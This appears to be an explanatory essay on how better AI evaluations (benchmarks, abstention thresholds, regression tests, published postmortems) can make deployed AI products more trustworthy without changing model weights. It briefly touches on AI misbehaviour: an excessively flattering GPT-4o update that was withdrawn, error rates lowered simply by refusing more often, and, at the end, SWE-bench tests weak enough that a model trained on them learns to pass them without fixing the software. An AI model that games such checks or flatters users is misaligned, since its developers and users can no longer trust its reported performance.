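# Evaluation Quality and the Trustworthiness of Deployed AI Systems

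## What do trust, trustworthiness, capability and reliability mean for an AI product?

An AI evaluation is any procedure that produces evidence about how an AI system behaves. Evaluations include benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems), deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and monitoring of a product in daily use. Developers use them to decide what to release, and buyers and regulators use them to decide what to accept. One proposal for making AI products more trustworthy is to evaluate them better, even if the underlying models become no more capable.

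Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that people can trust bridges, medicines and food because of the rigorous testing regimes behind them. They argue that AI products need the same rigour but do not yet have it, because current benchmarks and audits cannot give assurance about how a system performs in different domains or for different groups of users.

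The history they cite supports something broader than testing. The campaigner Ralph Nader credited much of the improvement in American road safety to government standards that regulators enforced, with monitoring that led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s. Regulators could get cars off the road as well as measure them. A case from medicine is a closer example of better evidence about an unchanged product. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccination could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. This led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most at risk, but the vaccine's formula stayed the same.

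### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on that system for a given purpose. Because trust is a fact about the user and trustworthiness a fact about the product, either can change without the other.

Trustworthiness has to be judged for a given purpose. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill observes that anyone asked "Do you trust fishmongers?" would sensibly reply "To do what?" She might trust a particular schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Judging whether someone is trustworthy means asking whether they are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill has competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they forget. A later briefing, *Trust,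 Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), defines reliability as being consistently competent and honest, so being competent only some of the time is not enough.

Some philosophers would object to applying the concept of trust to software. The University of Nottingham's *Society and communities* ties trust to the possibility of betrayal. In its example, a person relies on a desk to hold up a computer, but the desk has not betrayed anyone if it slips. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* records substantial disagreement about what trust is and how it relates to reliance. For judging products, reliance seems to be enough. A customer who relies on a wrong answer loses the same money whether or not software can betray anyone, and the company that sells the software can certainly betray its customers.

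Researchers who study how people work with machines have used the thinner notion of trust for decades. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Usage figures are therefore an imperfect measure of trust and a worse measure of trustworthiness.

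Trust in an AI product is calibrated when it matches the product's trustworthiness, so that people use a product that warrants trust and leave alone one that does not. Harm comes from mismatches, when people use a product that does not warrant trust or avoid one that does.

- Overtrust is high trust in a product that does not warrant it, and it leads to what Lee and See call misuse. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground.
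- Distrust is low trust in a product that warrants more, and it leads to disuse. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit.

Overtrust and disuse are both familiar outside engineering. O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) describes investors who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles because they mistakenly believed the vaccine was more dangerous. Disuse is probably easy to undercount because it leaves little trace, whereas overtrust tends to end in an incident that somebody investigates.

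Increasing trust is therefore a poor goal. Lee and See advise engineers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and O'Neill aims for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. A better evaluation of a bad product should lower trust in it, and that would count as a success.

A correct overall level of trust is not enough when a product does several things. Lee and See also consider how precisely trust varies with a system's capability (resolution) and whether it applies to particular functions and moments (specificity). A shopper might reasonably trust a store's chatbot to find an order number but still check its answers about the returns policy.

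AI researchers do not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, for articles from 2018 to 2025 containing the word "trustworthiness". They found 241 and reviewed the 43 that engaged with the idea, reporting a "problematic conflation" of measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some papers used rating scales or counted how often participants agreed with the system's answer. Others used technical scores such as precision, and few explained how the two kinds of measure relate. Agreement is especially misleading because a participant who copies a wrong answer raises it as much as one who copies a right answer.

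The same review found that 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly verify or validate what they had measured. Of the nine that did, five relied on surveys, which mostly measure what people think, and users' greater confidence in a product does not show that the product is better. Twenty-one papers treated transparency as a dimension of trustworthiness, and three included reliability. The review covered only two ethics conferences, and engineering venues may well show a different balance.

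### Models, products and the refund agent

A model is a trained network, defined by its weights, the numbers set during training. Users rarely interact with a model alone. They usually use a deployed system, or product, which combines the model with instructions, tools, settings, safeguards and an interface. A system that takes actions through tools over several steps to complete a task is an agent.

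An online shop might use a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The model supplies the language ability and much of the decision-making. The shop adds its returns policy, a connection to the order database, a tool that sends money and perhaps a rule that staff must approve refunds above a certain sum. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), uses a similar case to show how a weakness such as fabrication takes different forms in a model and in a product. A general-purpose model might fabricate a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. An agent that can act could pay the wrong refund, or report a refund that it never made.

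Two companies could build products on the same model that warrant very different degrees of reliance. If trustworthiness is a property of the product, it can improve without any change to the model's weights, which is what makes the proposal plausible.

Capability is what a system can do under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does this when conditions vary in ordinary ways. Lee and See put capability and trustworthiness on a single axis in their diagram of calibrated trust, though elsewhere they describe trustworthy automation as automation that performs efficiently and reliably. A single axis is too coarse for AI products because a product, like O'Neill's forgetful friends, can be capable without being reliable. For example, a refund agent may perfectly handle a difficult case in a demonstration, such as an order split across two cards with one item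 missing, and then mishandle a simple return because the customer worded the request oddly.

Predictability is separate from the failure rate. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 requests a day and settles 97% of them correctly, leaving 30 errors. If all 30 involve customers who paid with gift cards, the shop can have staff handle gift-card refunds and leave the rest to the agent. If the errors have no visible pattern, the shop must check everything or accept the losses. The agent's capability and average score are the same in both cases, but the predictable failures are easier to handle. Lee and See report that, in studies of older automation, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and that people do rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand.

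### What an evaluation consists of

Every evaluation combines a set of tasks, the conditions under which the system attempts them, a rule for scoring the results and an inference from the score. For the refund agent, the tasks might be several hundred customer messages, some clear, some muddled and some fraudulent. For the conditions, Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, while isolating the test so that it cannot affect live services.

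Scoring is easy when there is an objective check, such as whether the right sum reached the right account. Other criteria, such as whether the agent clearly explained a refusal, require judgement. Human graders remain the most reliable option but are slow and expensive. A second language model can grade at scale, but its scores may vary from run to run and may reflect the same biases as the system under test.

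The inference from a test result to a conclusion is the easiest part to overlook. Concluding from an agent's 97% score that it can issue refunds of up to £50 without approval requires a threshold and an argument. Singapore AISI suggests listing the failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score and, where no absolute standard exists, comparing the system with its earlier versions or with people who do the same job. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), distinguishes checking whether a system performs as its maker claims from judging it against independent criteria. Checking a claim more often yields a yes-or-no finding, and consumer law offers remedies if the claim is false. But a product can meet modest claims and still be unfit for a particular buyer.

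Validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to draw conclusions about, so a test can be valid for one conclusion but not for another. A multiple-choice exam in consumer law has some validity as a test of legal knowledge but very little as a test of whether an agent pays out the correct sum. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that runs properly but that users often misunderstand and misapply. Testing whether the code runs would miss this problem, while testing its legibility might catch it. They also cite a count showing that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, though that share may have risen since.

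Measurement error is the gap between a test's score and the score a perfect measurement would give. Weidinger and colleagues recall that early thermometers disagreed with one another until their makers found a dependable liquid. AI systems pose a further difficulty because the same input can lead to different outputs, so a single run is only a sample of what the system does.

A simple formula shows how the two problems differ. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulation of the market for AI models in which a company's abilities are a list of six numbers, *c*, for qualities such as coding, safety and communication. Each benchmark has a matching list of weights, *w*. A measured score is a random draw from a normal distribution:

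score ~ N(*c* · *w*, σ² / *n*)

The mean, *c* · *w*, is the weighted sum of the abilities. The variance shrinks as the number of test items, *n*, grows. For independent pass-or-fail tasks with a true success rate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*), which is three percentage points with 100 tasks and one and a half with 400. Adding tasks does not correct the wrong weights, however. If a benchmark rewards coding, even a perfectly precise score misleads a buyer who needs clear communication. For realism, the simulation also publishes the highest score the company has obtained so far, so lucky draws push the published score up over time without unlucky ones to offset them.

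Evaluation quality covers both problems. It is how accurately and precisely a person can learn from an evaluation what they need to know about a system in its intended use.

### Three claims in one proposal

The idea that better evaluation could make AI products more trustworthy contains three claims: that better tests change what companies release, how they build models, and what users believe. O'Neill draws a related distinction for financial audits, which can give managers a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence about whom to trust. She adds that some systems of accountability do neither.

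The claim about what gets released fits the proposal most directly. A shop that learns where its refund agent fails can delay the launch, add an approval step or keep the agent away from gift cards, all without changing the model. Dave and colleagues note that leading developers have already tied some release decisions to internal capability tests. The claim still depends on someone having both the authority and the motive to act on a bad result, as the car regulators did.

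Tests can also influence the models themselves, because developers use popular benchmarks to define progress and direct their research accordingly. Any resulting gain comes from changing the model, so it cannot show what evaluation achieves when the model stays the same. Developers can also raise the score without improving what it was supposed to measure.

Trust is a matter of what users believe about a product, and changing that belief does not change the product. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, published scores influence which company's model customers adopt but have no effect on how well it meets their needs. Better information could still prevent harm by steering people away from uses for which a product is unsuited, and lost sales might push its maker to improve it. Both effects depend on evidence that ordinary buyers can use. O'Neill, in *Trust and Accountability in a Digital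 Age* (2019), accepts consumer rankings as a basis for trust only if they come from a representative sample of people responding to a standardised product. An AI product that behaves differently under each customer's settings, and sometimes from one answer to the next, does not easily meet that condition.

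## How can a better test make a product more dependable when the model stays the same?

An evaluation makes a product more dependable only if somebody acts on the result. If a shop's refund agent mishandles 3% of requests before a test, it will otherwise mishandle 3% afterwards. Without changing the model's weights, a company can withhold a product that fails, choose which tasks the product receives, or set a level of confidence below which the product declines to act or hands the case to a person. It can also look for faults that its own updates introduced and undo them.

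### When a test result has value

In all four routes, a better test can improve outcomes only if it changes a decision. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a paper on treating fever in rural Burkina Faso, applies this to medicine. Malaria can kill a young child and treatment is fairly cheap, so a clinician with no test available will reasonably treat any child with a fever. A rapid test costs money, and it is worth using only if the clinician might withhold malaria treatment after a negative result.

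*DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, gives the arithmetic. Without a test, a decision-maker picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, *U*. With a test, they see a result *r*, revise their beliefs, and pick the best action for that result. The value of testing is the difference, less the cost of the test, *c*, which includes waiting time as well as money:

value = Σ P(*r*) · max E[*U*(*a*) | *r*] − max E[*U*(*a*)] − *c*

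If the same action is best after every possible result, the first two terms are equal and the test is worth −*c*. Leaving cost aside, a test's value cannot be negative for someone who interprets the results correctly, because they can always ignore them. A company that misreads the results can end up worse off than if it had never tested.

*A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) gives an example in which a planner must choose between two messages without knowing which of two states the world is in. The better message yields 8.8 points on average. Learning the state before choosing raises the average to 10.8, and the whole gain comes from the state in which the planner switches messages.

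A test result can benefit users only if it leads someone to act differently. That person may act later or work elsewhere, as when a result guides research or supports a lawsuit. The principle also implies that a result is more useful to someone who can respond to it in more ways, and *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) formalizes this idea. A shop that can respond to a poor score only by cancelling its refund agent benefits less from the score than a shop that can also lower the agent's spending limit.

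### Deciding what ships

Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate products, 500 of them good, and releases only those that pass a test. If the test is right 90% of the time for good and bad products alike, 450 good products and 50 bad ones pass, so 90% of the released products are good. If the test is right only 60% of the time, 300 good products and 200 bad ones pass, so only 60% of the released products are good. The candidates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which ones the company releases.

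Testing leaves the average opinion of the candidates unchanged. Before the test, anyone who knows the numbers should give each product a 50% chance of being good. After the more accurate test, they should give 90% to the half that passed and 10% to the half that failed, which still averages 50%. After the weaker test, the figures are 60% and 40%, with the same average. This holds for any honest test whose results people interpret correctly. Economists define information this way, as a spread of possible later beliefs whose average equals the belief held beforehand. If the company tested every product and released them all, customers who saw the results could choose more wisely, but the products on sale would be no better.

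The gain shrinks if the company keeps retesting products that fail. Each bad product has a 10% chance of passing on any attempt. If the company allows five attempts, changes nothing between them and accepts a single pass, 41% of the bad products get through, assuming the errors are independent. Nearly all the good ones also pass, so about 71% of the released products are good instead of 90%.

A test's value also depends on what the company believed beforehand. Suppose releasing a good product gains 1 and releasing a bad one loses 1, so release makes sense whenever the chance that the product is good is above 50%. The 90% test can change the decision only if that chance was between 10% and 90% before the test. Above that range, even a product that fails is more likely good than bad. For the 60% test, the range is 40% to 60%. A more accurate test is therefore useful to more companies, including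 some that were already fairly confident.

Higher stakes can make the same test useless for the opposite reason. If a good release gains 1 and a bad one loses 10, a product needs at least a 10/11 chance of being good, or about 91%, to justify release. When half of the candidates are good, a product that passes the 90% test has only a 90% chance of being good, so the company shouldn't release any candidate. The company needs a more accurate test, or a smaller launch that limits the possible loss.

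Companies sometimes choose a smaller launch. In April 2026 Anthropic was offering its new model Mythos only to selected large firms, saying that the model's ability to find and exploit software weaknesses posed security risks. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) also reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power, which would have been another reason to restrict an expensive model. Outsiders can't easily tell how much test results influence such a decision. Companies can also reverse a release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o within days.

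### Choosing which tasks the system gets

A company can use a product for some tasks and not others. Suppose that a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks, and testing shows that 70 of the errors fall in one recognisable group of 150 tasks, such as gift-card refunds for the refund agent. The error rate in that group is 47%. If staff handle the group, the agent makes 30 errors in the remaining 850 tasks, a rate of 3.5%. If the errors were spread evenly, removing any 150 tasks would remove about 15 errors and leave 85 in 850, which is still 10%.

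The value of dividing tasks between the model and staff depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct answer from the model is worth 1, an error is worth −10, and a task that staff handle is worth 0.5 after accounting for wages, delay and staff mistakes.

| Arrangement | Tasks for the agent | Agent's errors | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles everything | 1,000 | 100 | 900 − 1,000 = −100 |
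| Staff handle everything | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Staff handle the weak group | 850 | 30 | 820 − 300 + 75 = 595 |
| Staff handle 150 tasks, errors spread evenly | 850 | 85 | 765 − 850 + 75 = −10 |

The split's 695 advantage over full automation overstates what the finer test contributed, because a company that knew only the 10% error rate should have given all the work to staff, for a value of 500. Compared with that choice, learning where the errors fall adds 95, because the company can automate 850 tasks that it would otherwise have been right to give to staff.

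If the agent does a task with error rate *e*, the task is worth 1 − 11*e* to the company, which exceeds 0.5 only when *e* is below about 4.5%. The agent made 30 errors on the remaining 850 tasks, a rate of 3.5%, which is slightly below that limit. But the 95% interval runs from roughly 2.3% to 4.8%, so the company cannot be sure that the true rate is low enough. It should also confirm on fresh tasks that the weak group is weak, because an analyst who sorts errors by payment method, region, language and time of day will probably find some group that looks bad by chance.

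The weak group must be recognisable before the agent acts, and many weak groups are harder to spot than a payment method. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predict whether a model will succeed at a task from what the task demands. They used a language model to rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and how unusual the question is. They then used those ratings, and a measure of how easy each question is to guess, to train a statistical predictor of which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly.

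Zhou and colleagues judged the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their predictor averaged 0.84 on questions from tasks like those it had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast scores exactly 0.5, because every question gets the same predicted chance of success. A buyer can use the average to help choose between two models, but not to decide which tasks to hand to staff.

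The article has since appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one. It also gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 version reports 0.88 as the AUROC for GPT-4o, so the summary may be describing a ranking score as a share of correct forecasts. The models are now old, and the battery included few tasks that require a system to act over several steps. A shop would need to test the method on its own refund requests before relying on it.

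### Setting a threshold for abstention or human review

Sorting by type of task misses cases that are hard for reasons nobody anticipated. A product can instead decide case by case. The refund agent might produce a confidence score for each proposed payment and pass the low-scoring ones to staff. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or handing the task over, when failure is likely. Researchers study abstention as selective prediction.

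*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definitions. A predictor *f* produces an answer *f*(*x*) to a case *x*, and a selector *g* equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. With *y* as the correct answer and ℓ as the loss from a mistake, two quantities describe the result:

coverage = P(*g*(*x*) = 1)

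selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) | *g*(*x*) = 1]

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter rule for choosing which cases to answer can lower this risk, but only by reducing coverage.

To set the threshold, an evaluator runs the system on representative cases with known answers and records each confidence score and whether the answer was right. The evaluator can then calculate, for every possible threshold, how many cases the system would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong. The company picks a threshold that suits its costs and checks it on cases that were not used to choose it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces methods of this kind for neural networks to Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017, who used a network's highest output probability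 as its confidence and rejected enough cases to keep the error rate below a chosen level with high probability.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea of weighing the risk of an error against the downside of declining to act to Chow, who derived the best rule for this tradeoff in 1970. With the payoffs from the refund example, the agent should act when its chance of being right, *p*, satisfies *p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0.5, which means *p* must be above about 95.5%. If the penalty for an error were 1 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 75%. Two shops using the same agent could therefore be right to set different thresholds, and a developer that sets one threshold for all its customers will get it wrong for some of them.

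Raising the confidence threshold lowers the error rate only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If it is equally confident either way, a higher threshold discards correct and incorrect answers in equal proportion, and the error rate stays the same. The scores do not have to be accurate as probabilities. If payments that the agent rates at 99% are right only 95% of the time, a company that has measured this can still use the score to set a cut-off.

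*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows how much a better confidence signal can achieve without changing a model's weights. It tested two signals on models including Qwen-7B. One was the average likelihood the model assigned to the text of its answer, and the other came from asking the same model to check that answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen-7B answered only the 80% of questions that each signal ranked as most confident. It got 36.9% of those wrong with the likelihood signal and 27.1% wrong with self-checking. A company willing to tolerate a 10% error rate could let the model answer about 1% of the questions using likelihood, but 46% using self-checking.

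The improvement was much smaller on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. At 80% coverage, self-checking reduced the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a different signal, the total likelihood of the answer, reduced it to 37.5%. A smaller model, Qwen-1.5B, behaved erratically when the wording of the checking prompt changed. These are small models, and far stronger ones are now available, so the absolute error rates are a poor guide to current products. The difference between the two benchmarks is more informative, because it shows that a shop cannot assume a signal will work on its own questions just because it worked on someone else's.

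Tests also need to compare error rates at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions a system answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends this, arguing that common measures of abstention do not fully capture the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. Otherwise, a developer could halve a product's error rate just by making it refuse more often, and present the change as an improvement.

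### Detecting faults after a change

A product can change weekly even when the model's weights stay the same. Companies revise instructions, move requests between machines, shorten stored conversations and adjust settings to save time or money. Any of these changes can make the product worse, and an evaluation that detects the decline lets the company restore the earlier quality. A company that never compares the old and new versions side by side may not notice the decline.

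Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. One error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third sometimes caused the software that selects each next word to drop the most probable one.

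Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and could still complete a test task. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. For example, if a product's success rate falls from 90% to 87% and the company runs 400 separate tasks before and after, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the three-point fall could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and it committed to running them continuously on the live service.

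OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. User retention data gave the finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines. Other evaluations confirmed that performance fell as Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, so OpenAI improved the summarising method and added a warning for users. The team also ruled out several possible causes, including two months of changes to the product's instructions, and found no single large cause for the complaints.

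### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A later case at Anthropic is more useful because the company published an account of what it had tested, missed and changed. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

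On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much reasoning the model produces before it answers. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's evaluations, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company decided the trade-off was worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

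On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to make old sessions cheaper and quicker to resume. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, but because of a bug it kept clearing it at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and use tools oddly. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

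On 16 April, Anthropic released a new model called Opus 4.7 and added an instruction limiting the text between tool uses to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Together with other changes to the instructions, this made the product worse at coding. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

The company had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Neither employees' use of the product nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

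The clearing bug was especially hard to find. It got through human and automated reviews, several levels of automated testing, and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the customer version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

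Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, are ordinary for at least some customers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the software developer Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A test suite of only new sessions would have had poor validity for someone who works as he does, however many tasks it contained.

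The word limit went undetected for a different reason. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. The new instruction had arrived on 16 April, the same day as a new model, so comparing the product before and after that date would have mixed the two effects. Removing a line while keeping the model fixed, a procedure known as ablation, isolates the instruction's effect.

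Better testing was only part of what fixed the product. Anthropic misjudged what customers wanted when it chose medium effort, and its evaluations had already detected the loss in quality. Complaints led the company to reverse that choice, and it credits users' reports with allowing it to find and fix the problems as a whole. The broader evaluations clearly deserve credit for the removal of the word limit, which lasted four days, compared with about five weeks for the effort setting and two for the bug.

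The post-mortem may not explain everything that users experienced. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed a public complaint on 2 April based on 6,852 session files. VentureBeat reports that she dated the fall in reasoning to February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, her reported symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified, though the post-mortem does not verify all her claims. Nolan quotes the head of a security company whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which comes from a single evaluation of one change to the instructions.

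Anthropic then changed its procedures so that more of its staff would use the exact version that customers have. It would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's instructions, with continued ablations. It would also release any change that might reduce quality in exchange for something else to a small share of users for a trial period before wider release. The company had also rerun its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the clearing bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic planned to give the reviewer more of that context, although in this case finding the bug also required a more capable model.

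### Did lower reasoning effort reduce capability?

If restoring high effort made the product more capable, the episode would be weak evidence that testing helps when capability stays the same. Anthropic described medium effort as giving "slightly lower intelligence" and accepts that more reasoning generally produces better output.

The quality that users received by default fell, but capability, meaning performance under favourable conditions, did not. Users who selected high effort still got the same model with the same amount of reasoning as before. Anthropic added several notices about the setting, but most users left it at medium. An evaluator who tested Claude Code only at its best setting would have recorded no decline, while most customers were using a worse product.

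One can reasonably argue that the reversal in April improved the product by spending more on computing for each request, and that testing only showed the money was well spent. Reasoning takes computing power, so giving customers more reasoning is similar to giving them a larger model. A fair comparison would hold the computing budget fixed, or at least report it alongside the score.

The clearing bug doesn't present this difficulty because it made the product both worse and more expensive to run. With the reasoning discarded, the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Fixing the bug improved quality without a tradeoff. The word limit is an intermediate case, since it was meant to shorten responses and Opus 4.7 does better on hard problems when it writes more.

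### What the four routes cost

Withholding products, diverting tasks and declining to answer all reduce how much the system does, so a sceptic could object that most of this only rations a weak model. A product can achieve a perfect record by doing nothing. In the task-allocation example, the split reduces the agent's correct answers from 900 to 820 to avoid 70 errors, and staff still have to handle the 150 diverted requests. If each error subtracted only 1, the split would still be worth more than full automation, at 865 against 800, but its advantage would fall from 695 to 65.

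The lost coverage can be large. In the shipping example, the 90% test withholds 50 of the 500 good products from customers, and the 60% test withholds 200. On the science questions, Qwen-7B with the better confidence signal still had to leave 54% unanswered to bring its error rate down to 10%. That might be a failure for a product whose buyers expect an answer to nearly everything.

Staff also have to handle the diverted requests. At ten minutes each, 150 refund requests take 25 hours of staff time for every 1,000 that arrive, and those customers wait longer. If gift-card refunds always go to staff, the same customers wait every time, even though the agent would have handled slightly more than half of their requests correctly. Staff may also become less careful when most of the cases they review turn out to be fine, which would make the value of 0.5 for each human-handled task too high.

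Detecting faults takes engineering time and slows improvements. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to the Codex investigation for a week with no other duties, triaged more than 100 reports a day and then set up a permanent team. Anthropic's trial periods will delay good changes along with bad ones. But detecting faults doesn't require limiting what the product is used for. After Anthropic fixed the clearing bug, Claude Code could do more for its users, and nobody had to hand any work to a person.

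Even when testing limits how much a model is used, the result can be worth more than a moderate gain in capability. Suppose a new model makes 50 errors in 1,000 refund tasks, half as many as the old one, but nobody can find a pattern in them. Using it for every task is worth 950 − 500 = 450, which is less than giving all the work to staff and much less than the 595 from the older model with its known weakness. If the new model made only 20 errors, full automation would be worth 780, and the shop should switch.

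## When does measuring a model also change it?

A company can act on test results without changing the model's weights, for example by withholding a weak product, giving some tasks to staff or undoing a faulty update. But developers also use tests to choose which model to release and to train the next one. When they do, it is hard to tell whether users benefited from better evaluation or from a better model.

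### One scoring program, three uses

Suppose a short program checks the refund agent's work. After each attempt, it reads the payment records and returns 1 if the right sum reached the right account and 0 otherwise. An evaluator can use these scores to report that a finished model handled 90% of 400 customer messages correctly, and measuring the model this way doesn't change it.

A developer might instead have ten versions of the model, run the program on each and ship the one with the highest score. Testing doesn't change any of the versions, but it affects which one customers get. Choosing this way also inflates the winning score. If all ten versions have a true success rate of 90%, each score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores will then average about 92.3%, which is 2.3 points too high. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer has to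 test the winner again on new tasks.

The same program can also train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The algorithm needs a number for each attempt, called the reward, and the refund program can supply it without modification. Training differs from evaluation in that this number is used to update the weights instead of only being recorded.

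Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, treats the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the fact that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to verify. Preparation can widen the gap, as when a programming teacher writes test cases once and then uses them to check any number of submissions. "Verifier's law" is Wei's claim that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check. It has five conditions:

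- Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scale: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank several solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

The refund check meets the first four, and averaging it over many messages gives a graded score. Whether the agent explained a refusal clearly is harder to check, because customers disagree about clarity and judging it carefully takes longer. A developer who trained on whatever was easy to check would probably improve the agent's payments faster than its explanations. Wei expects AI in general to improve unevenly in this way.

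The law is a rule of thumb, and nobody has measured the proportion. The main evidence for it is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. That sample is favourable because, as Wei acknowledges, a benchmark would struggle to become popular without meeting the first four conditions. Some tasks also take longer to check than to attempt. For example, a person can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population takes years.

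Low noise is the condition that matters most for trustworthiness, because a fast, objective check can still pass bad work. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, asks AI systems to fix real problems in public software projects and checks the fixes with each project's own tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these tests are often too weak, so a patch can pass without resolving the problem. A developer who used such tests as a reward would be training a model to pass them, whether or not its patches fixed the software.

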